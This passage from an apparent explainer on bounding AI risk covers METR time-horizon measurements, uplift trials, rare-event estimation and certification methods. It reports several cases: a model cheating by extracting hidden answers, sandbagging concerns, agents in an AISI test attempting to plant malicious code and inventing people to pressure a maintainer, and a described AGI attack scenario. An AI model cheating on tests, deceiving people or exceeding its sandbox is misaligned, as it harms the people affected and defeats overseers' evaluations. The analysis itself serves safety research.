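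Sandbagging was harder to rule out. METR thought models of this kind could easily recognise its tests. It examined 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance, but admitted that this evidence was weak. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes similar checks on GPT-5 and lists assurances from OpenAI. In the November assessment, METR relied on such assurances without verifying them.

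METR based the projection on past growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models 60 days before release. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results as the worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

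METR judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would not be enough for either harm. A model with that horizon would still fail half the time on 20-hour tasks, and METR expected it to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long. People would have to check its work, and for some code, checking takes more than a tenth as long as writing it would have, which alone would prevent a tenfold acceleration. METR had also found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although the tools did well on tests.

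These choices were pessimistic, but they assumed steady growth. METR warned that it could not rule out a break in the trend from a breakthrough in methods or an especially large increase in computing power. A higher percentile would not have covered that possibility, just as more variation in the tsunami calculations for Fukushima did not add the missing earthquake source.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later measurements from METR's data file.

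| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

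The projection covered only OpenAI, whose released models stayed well below it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 13 hours 25 minutes but not 20 hours, so the lower figure would have been wrong within six months as a limit for the whole industry. The comparison is not exact, because METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. GPT-5's horizon rose by about 55% when METR measured the same model again.

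METR's judgement about the danger limit has held up better so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published that September, reports that the company's internal measures do not show that AI has sustainably doubled the pace of development, let alone increased it tenfold.

### Why measurements become unreliable above 16 hours

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. None is longer than 30 hours.

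METR finds a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table imply a β of about 0.6. With that value, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed on 46% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 24-hour horizon on 56%. Over five tasks, the expected difference in the number completed is half a task. Results on the longest tasks can therefore barely distinguish a model with a 12-hour horizon from one with a 24-hour horizon.

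With so little data on the hardest tasks, performance on much easier ones has a large effect on the horizon. When METR (2026) replaced Opus 4.6's imperfect results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR's staff estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions, and about one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than labeled, since the largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. Most of the corrections METR tried would lower the best models' horizons, but a bound depends on the upper end of the interval, which is about 60 hours for Opus 4.6.

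A time horizon measured mostly on software tasks does not set an upper limit on what a model can do in other fields. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. A model could also have an unusually long horizon in a field nobody has tested.

The problem became acute in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

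| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these robust. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when estimating how well a model does honest work, but it is optimistic in a safety argument, because getting around a test's restrictions can itself take a dangerous skill. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this choice had changed the estimate by about an hour. METR still concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion is probably a good best estimate, but it is no longer an upper bound on what the model can do.

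Longer tasks would help, and METR accepts in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it must build them. They are slow to make because someone has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

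### What a trial with 153 novices can rule out

Tests on a computer cannot show whether a model would help someone in a real laboratory, where much depends on manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind involved in producing a virus. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet.

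Only 5.2% of participants with the models and 6.6% of those without completed the core sequence of tasks. But in the pooled results of the separate tasks, participants with a model were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as those without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The best estimate is 1.4, but the interval includes 1, which means no effect, so the trial did not establish that the models helped. It also did not establish that they made little difference, because the results are compatible with a model more than doubling a novice's chance of success. If regulators had decided that doubling this chance was unacceptable, the trial would not show whether the models were safe or dangerous, because the estimate is below that limit and the upper end of the interval is above it.

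Even 2.62 is not a worst case. The interval allows for chance differences among the participants and tasks, but not for differences between attackers and volunteers. An attacker might have more time, more practice with AI, or a model retrained to help with weapons. A trial designed to produce an upper bound would use participants and models chosen to make success as likely as possible. Hong and colleagues instead studied how much ordinary novices benefit, which is an equally reasonable question.

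The trial is also weak evidence of what later models can do. An upper limit for one model applies to another only if the second is no more capable. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Mythos Preview had one about five times as long the following April. Those are software tasks, and skill in biology may have grown more slowly, but there is no good reason to assume that it stayed the same. The models the trial's participants used were already out of date when it appeared in February 2026.

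### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

The large AI companies have published thresholds of dangerous capability and promised stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Until early 2025, they could usually argue that a new model was below the important thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When it announced Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had not determined that the model could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards.

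OpenAI took a similar approach to biology. In November 2025 it said it was treating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in that field, like its other recent models, and applied the corresponding safeguards. But it said the model did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

Claims that models cannot do AI research became harder to support as models began to pass the tests. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests in this area, scoring too near the top for the results to be informative. Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who work with a model every day are well placed to notice its weaknesses,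 and their opinions may be more informative than an easy test. But those opinions are based on ordinary use, and the model may be capable of more.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that the company also considered Opus 4.6 under-elicited on one test of its ability to carry out sabotage. He argues that developers should be very sceptical when a model fails such a test, because a model hiding the ability would fail on purpose.

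An inability argument uses tests that are easier than the real attack. If a model fails them, the developer has some reason to think it would also fail at the attack. Passing them removes that reassurance but does not prove the model is dangerous, because the attack may still be too hard for it. As models improve, they pass the easier tests first, and developers go through a period when they can show neither safety nor danger. The length of this period depends partly on how quickly anyone can build harder tests.

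Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. By the September launch, OpenAI had stated that the model had reached that level. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that such a model can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. According to OpenAI, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine during testing. Finding real flaws in widely used software is direct evidence of this ability, and much stronger than a high score on practice exercises.

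OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at building such attacks. A perfect score shows that the model can do at least what the test requires, but gives no upper limit on its abilities.

That month, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with making known chemical and biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1, but did not think the model had reached CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon. It argued that Opus 5.5 shares several weaknesses that had already ruled out CB-2 for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and that these limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. This is a good inability argument if designing a new weapon requires the missing abilities. The argument is weaker for a group that already has an expert and needs help with everything else.

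Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is still far from replacing its scientists and engineers in AI research, and that outside testing produced consistent findings. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, but did not aim to check whether the model had crossed any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. The lack of a sustained doubling in the pace of development is useful evidence about what AI has done so far, but it is less useful as a limit on what the model could do, because Anthropic's staff may not yet have found the best ways to use it.

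Treating "cannot rule out" as "dangerous" has drawbacks, since safeguards against cyberattacks also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic says it is working to reduce these errors in the cyber filters on Opus 5.5. Treating the phrase as a formality could be much worse. A developer can help readers judge how worried to be by explaining whether a model came close to completing a realistic attack or only passed tests that had become too easy.

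METR has begun to ask for other kinds of evidence. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining incidents inside AI companies, whether a company's AI agents could do serious harm there without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. As of November 2026, METR's list of evaluation reports included Opus 5.5 but not GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks these abilities, so the case for releasing it in any other form depends on those restrictions and on how the model behaves.

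## Upper limits on how often an AI system will cause harm

When a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, the safety argument has to be about how often the model will do it. Let p be the chance that the model causes harm in a single use. The danger limit, L, is now the highest rate anyone will accept, and the developer has to show that p is less than L. The most direct way is to test the model many times and see whether it causes harm.

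### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose that a model goes through n independent trials without causing harm. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the tester rules out every value of p that gives it less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is the 95% upper limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3 ÷ n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. The 59 runs that reactor analysts use come from the same formula, with p set at 5%.

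A model whose true rate of harm is one in ten million, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing this test by causing harm at least once in three million trials. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, so a tester who plans to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7 million trials. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful outputs, finding no failures supports a limit of 6 ÷ n rather than 3 ÷ n.

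Even a harm rate of one in a million queries may be far too high. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean 1,000 harmful answers daily.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Engineers met this problem when they began to put computers in charge of aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit would fail about once in ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at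 once, the wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion. A tester who can run the program for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance of a million more, must already believe before testing that the program is almost that reliable.

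Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that the earlier paper grew out of requirements for fewer than one failure in a billion hours. Even that rate implies about a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 similarly warns that such levels are very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

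Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three million hour-long tasks would take a single copy about 340 years, but 10,000 copies could finish them in less than two weeks. Similarly, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach one-in-a-billion reliability if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. But they added that someone must also judge whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it. This is a serious difficulty when the output is a long piece of code or a plan for an experiment.

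Developers normally correct a model when they find a fault. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to examine whether the resulting improvement could count as evidence. One program at first failed on 98% of its inputs, but after programmers removed six bugs it failed on fewer than one in 1,000. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the flight requirement after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that the possible damage from a bad correction has no limit. Strictly, then, a developer who retrains a model after a failure has a new model and must restart the count of clean trials from zero.

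Engineers can design a bridge to carry twice its expected load because they know that too much load makes it fail. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no quantity comparable to load. It fails on particular combinations of inputs that nobody thought of, and these need not be more extreme than the ones it handles well. A developer therefore cannot test a language model on prompts "twice as hard" as real ones and claim a safety factor of two.

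A good record with earlier products is only weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If a company's methods have succeeded n times out of n, and every success rate was considered equally likely beforehand, the chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh still has a one in twelve chance of being unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

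### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

If a behaviour is too rare to appear in tests, a researcher can try to estimate its probability from other information. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four ways of doing this on three very small language models. The behaviour was producing one particular token (a word or part of a word) immediately after random text of a certain kind, such as Python code or Spanish words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for the token to be likely to appear.

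Two of the methods use importance sampling, which means searching for inputs that produce the behaviour and then correcting for the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves on 30% of prompts that contain a certain word and never misbehaves otherwise. One prompt in a million contains the word. The researcher puts the word into half of the test prompts, so the model misbehaves on 15% of them. The word is now 500,000 times as common as it normally is, so the researcher divides 15% by 500,000 and gets three in ten million, which is the true rate.

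If the search never finds the word, the estimate is zero. The method is right on average over many runs, but a single run can miss the danger completely.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity. For each sample, the better one takes the numbers that the model computes just before choosing a token and splits them into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produce the rare token. The method can therefore give an estimate even when nobody has found an input that triggers the behaviour. The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent, but Wu and Hilton ensured only that they were uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

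Importance sampling was more accurate in the experiments than either extrapolation method. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for an input that produces a particular output can be hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards to find an input. It is still easy to estimate how often a chosen output occurs by treating the codes as random.

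None of these methods gives an upper limit, and the published results slightly overstate their accuracy. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true rates before scoring them, partly because their scoring formula cannot handle an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer who needs the estimate would not know the true rates. They propose a score that can handle zeros and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance.

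The better method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on two of the three small models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation could win because it tends to err high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophe might prefer it for that reason. But the extrapolation is "conservative" only in a weak sense, because a method that usually overestimates can still give too low an estimate for the one behaviour that matters.

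Producing a single token in a four-layer model is also very different from the harms people worry about. A developer can easily block a known token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the worrying behaviours involve long outputs, or plans that a model carries out in the world.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, worked with full-sized models and more realistic harms. They began by observing that a query has some probability of producing a harmful answer even if the model refuses almost every time. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance of getting it at least once is 63%.

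The forecast uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and assumes that they follow a known pattern from the statistics of extreme events. Suppose, using invented figures that follow the pattern in the paper, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of one in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will have one in ten. A test on 1,000 queries would probably have found nothing, even though the model would eventually fail as the number of queries grew.

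To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings for this task. They also forecast how often a model given different instructions would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were more accurate, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently from how it answers such questions.

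The forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time. That is better than even for a best estimate, but an upper limit that fails a third of the time is not much use. A developer could sensibly multiply the forecast by a safety factor large enough to have covered nearly all the past errors, but that factor would come from simulated deployments of at most 90,000 queries, whereas real deployments handle billions. The result would be an extrapolation with a fairly good record and, like METR's projection of time horizons, would depend on a trend continuing.

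Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. They advise developers to take test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may change their queries after seeing how the model responds.

### Certifying small changes to an input

A mathematical proof can give stronger assurance than a forecast. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves one of the best-known examples, a theorem about image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a panda by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Randomised smoothing guarantees that no alteration below a certain size will change the label.

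The developer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a probability of at least q, the label is safe against every alteration smaller than

R = σ × z(q),

where z(q) is the number of standard deviations above the average that a bell curve stays below with probability q. The intuition is that a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud still overlaps with where it was, and a label with a large majority can't lose it.

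Nobody knows q exactly, so the developer estimates it by counting how many noisy copies get the same label. If all of 100,000 copies do, q is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, by the same reasoning as for failure-free trials. That gives R = 3.8σ. If σ is 0.5 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, R is about 1.9.

This is a worst-case bound because it covers every alteration within the radius, including ones no attacker has invented. But the radius is small. R measures the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If the changes are spread evenly, a radius of 1.9 allows each value to change by only about one step on the usual scale of 256. Turning the picture slightly, or photographing the same panda from the other side, would normally take it far outside the radius. The theorem guarantees only that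 the label stays the same, so a wrong label can also have a certificate.

The certificate applies in use only if the developer runs the smoothed version and attackers keep their alterations within the radius. The developer can ensure only the first condition. With language models, it also isn't clear what the radius should measure, because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, while an attacker can rewrite a whole request without changing its meaning.

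### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), sets out a much more ambitious plan. Developers would build a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world and specify precisely which effects are unacceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification in that model or, failing that, put an upper limit on the probability of a violation. This is easier to imagine for a controller that moves lifts in a building than for an assistant that answers questions from millions of people.

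Littlewood and Strigini had already identified the main difficulty with proofs in 1993, which is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the actual product in the world. Bridge designers allow for the gap between description and reality by adding a margin of strength, but Littlewood and Strigini had argued that software has no obvious equivalent. Proofs can also contain mistakes, though they thought better tools would greatly reduce that problem. They suggested that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that no such problems existed yet.

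That last judgement now looks too pessimistic, since programmers have proved that a small operating-system kernel called seL4 does what its specification requires. But the proof assumes that the hardware works as described. Andrew Dickson raised a similar objection to the newer plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that nobody can model people, biology and the physical world in enough detail for a proof to rule out the most serious threats.

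Supporters can answer that the model of the world does not need to be accurate everywhere if its errors overstate the danger. LA-602, for example, assumed a nitrogen nucleus that reacted more readily than any real one. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which assumptions were pessimistic. For an AI system that persuades people or writes software, it is often unclear which simplifications would make the modelled world more dangerous than the real one.

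### A harm bound that does not require one trusted model

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues try to avoid relying on a single trusted model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), they consider an analyst who has a set of theories about how the world works, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights as data arrive. Before the AI system acts, the analyst works out how likely the action is to cause harm under each theory.

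The proof rests on a fact about updating. The data come from the world as the true theory describes it, so they seldom count heavily against that theory. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. It resembles a gambler in a fair casino, who has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning a stake into twenty times as much. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the following holds at every time and for every action:

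true chance of harm ≤ the greatest value of [weight of a theory × chance of harm under it] ÷ [δ × prior weight of the true theory].

An invented example with three theories shows how it works.

| Theory about the action | Prior weight | Weight after the data | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1 in a million | About 0.000001 |
| Slightly risky | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 |
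| Dangerous | 0.2 | 0.000001 | Certain | 0.000001 |

The analyst doesn't know which theory is true, but can safely use the lowest prior weight, 0.2. With δ at 0.05, the divisor is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Dividing the largest product, 0.00005, by 0.01 shows that the true chance of harm is at most 0.005, or one in 200.

The same fact about updating also allows a tighter limit here. The true theory's weight probably never falls below 0.01, so the analyst can drop the dangerous theory and use the worse of the other two, which gives a limit of one in 1,000. As in the sea wall example, the analyst takes the worst case from a set of admissible inputs, which here are the remaining theories.

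The formula gives a much weaker limit with a realistic number of theories. If there are a million, all with the same prior weight, the divisor is 0.00000005. For a limit of one in 1,000, the data must then reduce the weight of any theory that predicts harm with certainty to below one in 20 billion. When δ is 0.05, the bound may also have a 5% chance of failing at some point. An analyst who wants the total risk below one in a million must therefore choose a δ below one in a million, which makes the bound at least 50,000 times weaker.

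The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list, which no amount of data can confirm. If every theory leaves out the same mechanism, as the Castle Bravo fallout forecasts did, the weights will concentrate on whichever wrong theory fits best, and the limit may be far too low. Someone also has to define harm precisely enough for each theory to predict it. Finally, the list would be so long that an AI system could only approximate the weights, and the theorem covers only exact weights.

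### When the tests differ from the use

Most of these statistical arguments assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another.

There is a way to do it if one knows how different the environments are. Suppose that no input is more than c times as common in use as it was in the tests. Then:

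rate of harm in use ≤ c × rate of harm in the tests.

If some inputs are 1,000 times as common in use as in the tests, a limit of one in a million rises to one in 1,000. If people send the model something that could never have appeared in the tests, that ratio is infinite and the tests give no limit.

The inputs a model receives shift as it improves and people find new uses for it, and attackers also shift them deliberately. If a phrase makes a model drop its safeguards but would appear by chance in only one prompt in a billion, a test of three million random prompts would almost certainly miss it. Once someone posts the phrase online, an attacker can use it every time, and the failure rate on those prompts rises from one in a billion to nearly 100%.

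A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. To catch this, Wu and Hilton propose drawing test inputs from a range so wide that anything the model could meet in real use has some probability, however small, of being drawn. A model that would ever do something catastrophic in use would then have some chance of doing so in the test. But c would be enormous. An ordinary working day might come up once in a trillion draws, so the tester would have to show that catastrophe was much rarer than that. This is why they want methods that can handle tiny probabilities, although their own experiments stop at one in a billion.

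Repeated trials don't correct this kind of error. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a million more tests that it recognises provide no more evidence than the first thousand did.

### Ten runs out of 122

*Incident Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although some of the actions had limited effects in the outside world.

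If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate would be 4.0% to 14.6%. The totals also allow a rough breakdown by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The combined figure of 8% is an average over the mix of models that AISI ran, and it does not describe any single model. A test with more Mythos 5 runs would probably have produced a higher figure.

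The runs were not independent, either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. If the first agent had given up early, several later runs might have gone differently, so the intervals in the table are too narrow.

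The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that the agent had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. AISI does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent realised that its actions were real, so recognising a test may sometimes make a model behave worse, if it treats the people it deceives as fictional.

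Treating 15% as an upper limit for ordinary use would be a mistake. These conditions were pessimistic in some respects, but nobody chose them to be the worst possible. A user could give an agent a longer task, or someone could order it to attack. The lower end of the interval is more informative, because ten such runs would be hard to explain if the rate under these conditions were one in 1,000.

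The interval estimates the rate of unsanctioned actions and gives little information about harm. With no confirmed harm in 122 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.5% per run, again assuming independence. Even this limit depends on the people who were on the receiving end of the actions. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

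### Harm before release

All this happened during a testing programme, before anyone decided whether to release anything. If a model can act on the internet during training or testing, its developer needs a safety case before each of those stages, because one made at release comes too late.

At that point there is no record of the model's behaviour to count, so the most promising approach is to limit what the model can reach. A program with no route to the internet cannot write to a software maintainer, whatever it is trying to do, so nobody has to predict its intentions. This limit holds only if the isolation works, and in the July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, the isolation OpenAI had relied on failed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to an unreleased model's access to outside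 systems by tightening its isolation, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened the safeguards.

AISI now recommends that testers assume a capable model may try to act outside its task, and limit in advance how far it could get. Similarly, reactor analysts must assume that a pump has failed. Because it is hard to estimate how often the model will try, testers make the pessimistic assumption that it always will.

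Testers can then measure how often the barriers fail. If they stage 300 independent escape attempts and the barriers stop all of them, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% per attempt. Here too the limit applies only to attempts like the staged ones. A model that is better at breaking into systems than the people who designed the attempts may find a route that none of the 300 tried, and the developer has to judge how likely that is.

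## Arguments that AI catastrophe follows even on favourable assumptions

A developer who cannot put an upper limit on the harm a model might do has not shown that the model is dangerous. Showing danger takes a separate argument that runs in the opposite direction. The analyst gives every uncertain quantity the most favourable value it could plausibly have and shows that catastrophe still follows. If H(x) is again the harm, A the set of admissible inputs and L the level at which catastrophe begins, the claim is:

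the least value of H(x), over all x in A, is at least L.

This is a lower bound on danger. A frightening scenario shows only that H(x) reaches L for some x in A, which is a much weaker result.

Suppose the most favourable figures for the storm in the sea-wall example are a tide of 0.8 m, a surge of 0.7 m and waves of 0.2 m, which add up to 1.7 m. The sea will then come over a 1.5 m wall, whatever the true figures are. If the wall is 4 m high, the pessimistic total of 5.0 m is above it and the favourable total is far below it, so the town might flood, but these figures don't show whether it will.

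The four conditions for a sound bound apply here in reverse. The analyst must list everything that could prevent the harm, since one forgotten pump or drain could save the town. The inputs must be truly favourable, the analyst must find the best combination of them, and the danger limit must not be set too low.

Many public warnings about AI claim only that harm is possible. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, which, taken literally, rules out only a probability of zero.

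### The attack in "AGI Ruin"

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that if people build a sufficiently powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI) with anything like present methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. He calls one possible attack his "lower-bound model". The AI gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble into a microscopic factory. The factory builds tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. The machines spread on the wind, enter people's blood and kill everyone at once.

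This argument sets a lower bound on what the AI could do. Yudkowsky reasons that engineers have already analysed in some detail machines that could copy themselves outdoors, so a system that thinks far better than they do could at least build them. The inference is sound if such machines are possible, because the AI's best available attack is at least as good as any particular one. But nobody has built such a machine. Yudkowsky notes that critics once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that this objection has become less common since the AI system AlphaFold 2. Predicting a protein's shape still falls far short of designing a machine that copies itself outdoors.

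Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book relies less on any one attack. It tells a story about an AI called Sable as an illustration, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a real superintelligence would use methods nobody had foreseen. They compare the outcome to an ice cube melting in hot water, which is easy to predict even though the path of each molecule is not.

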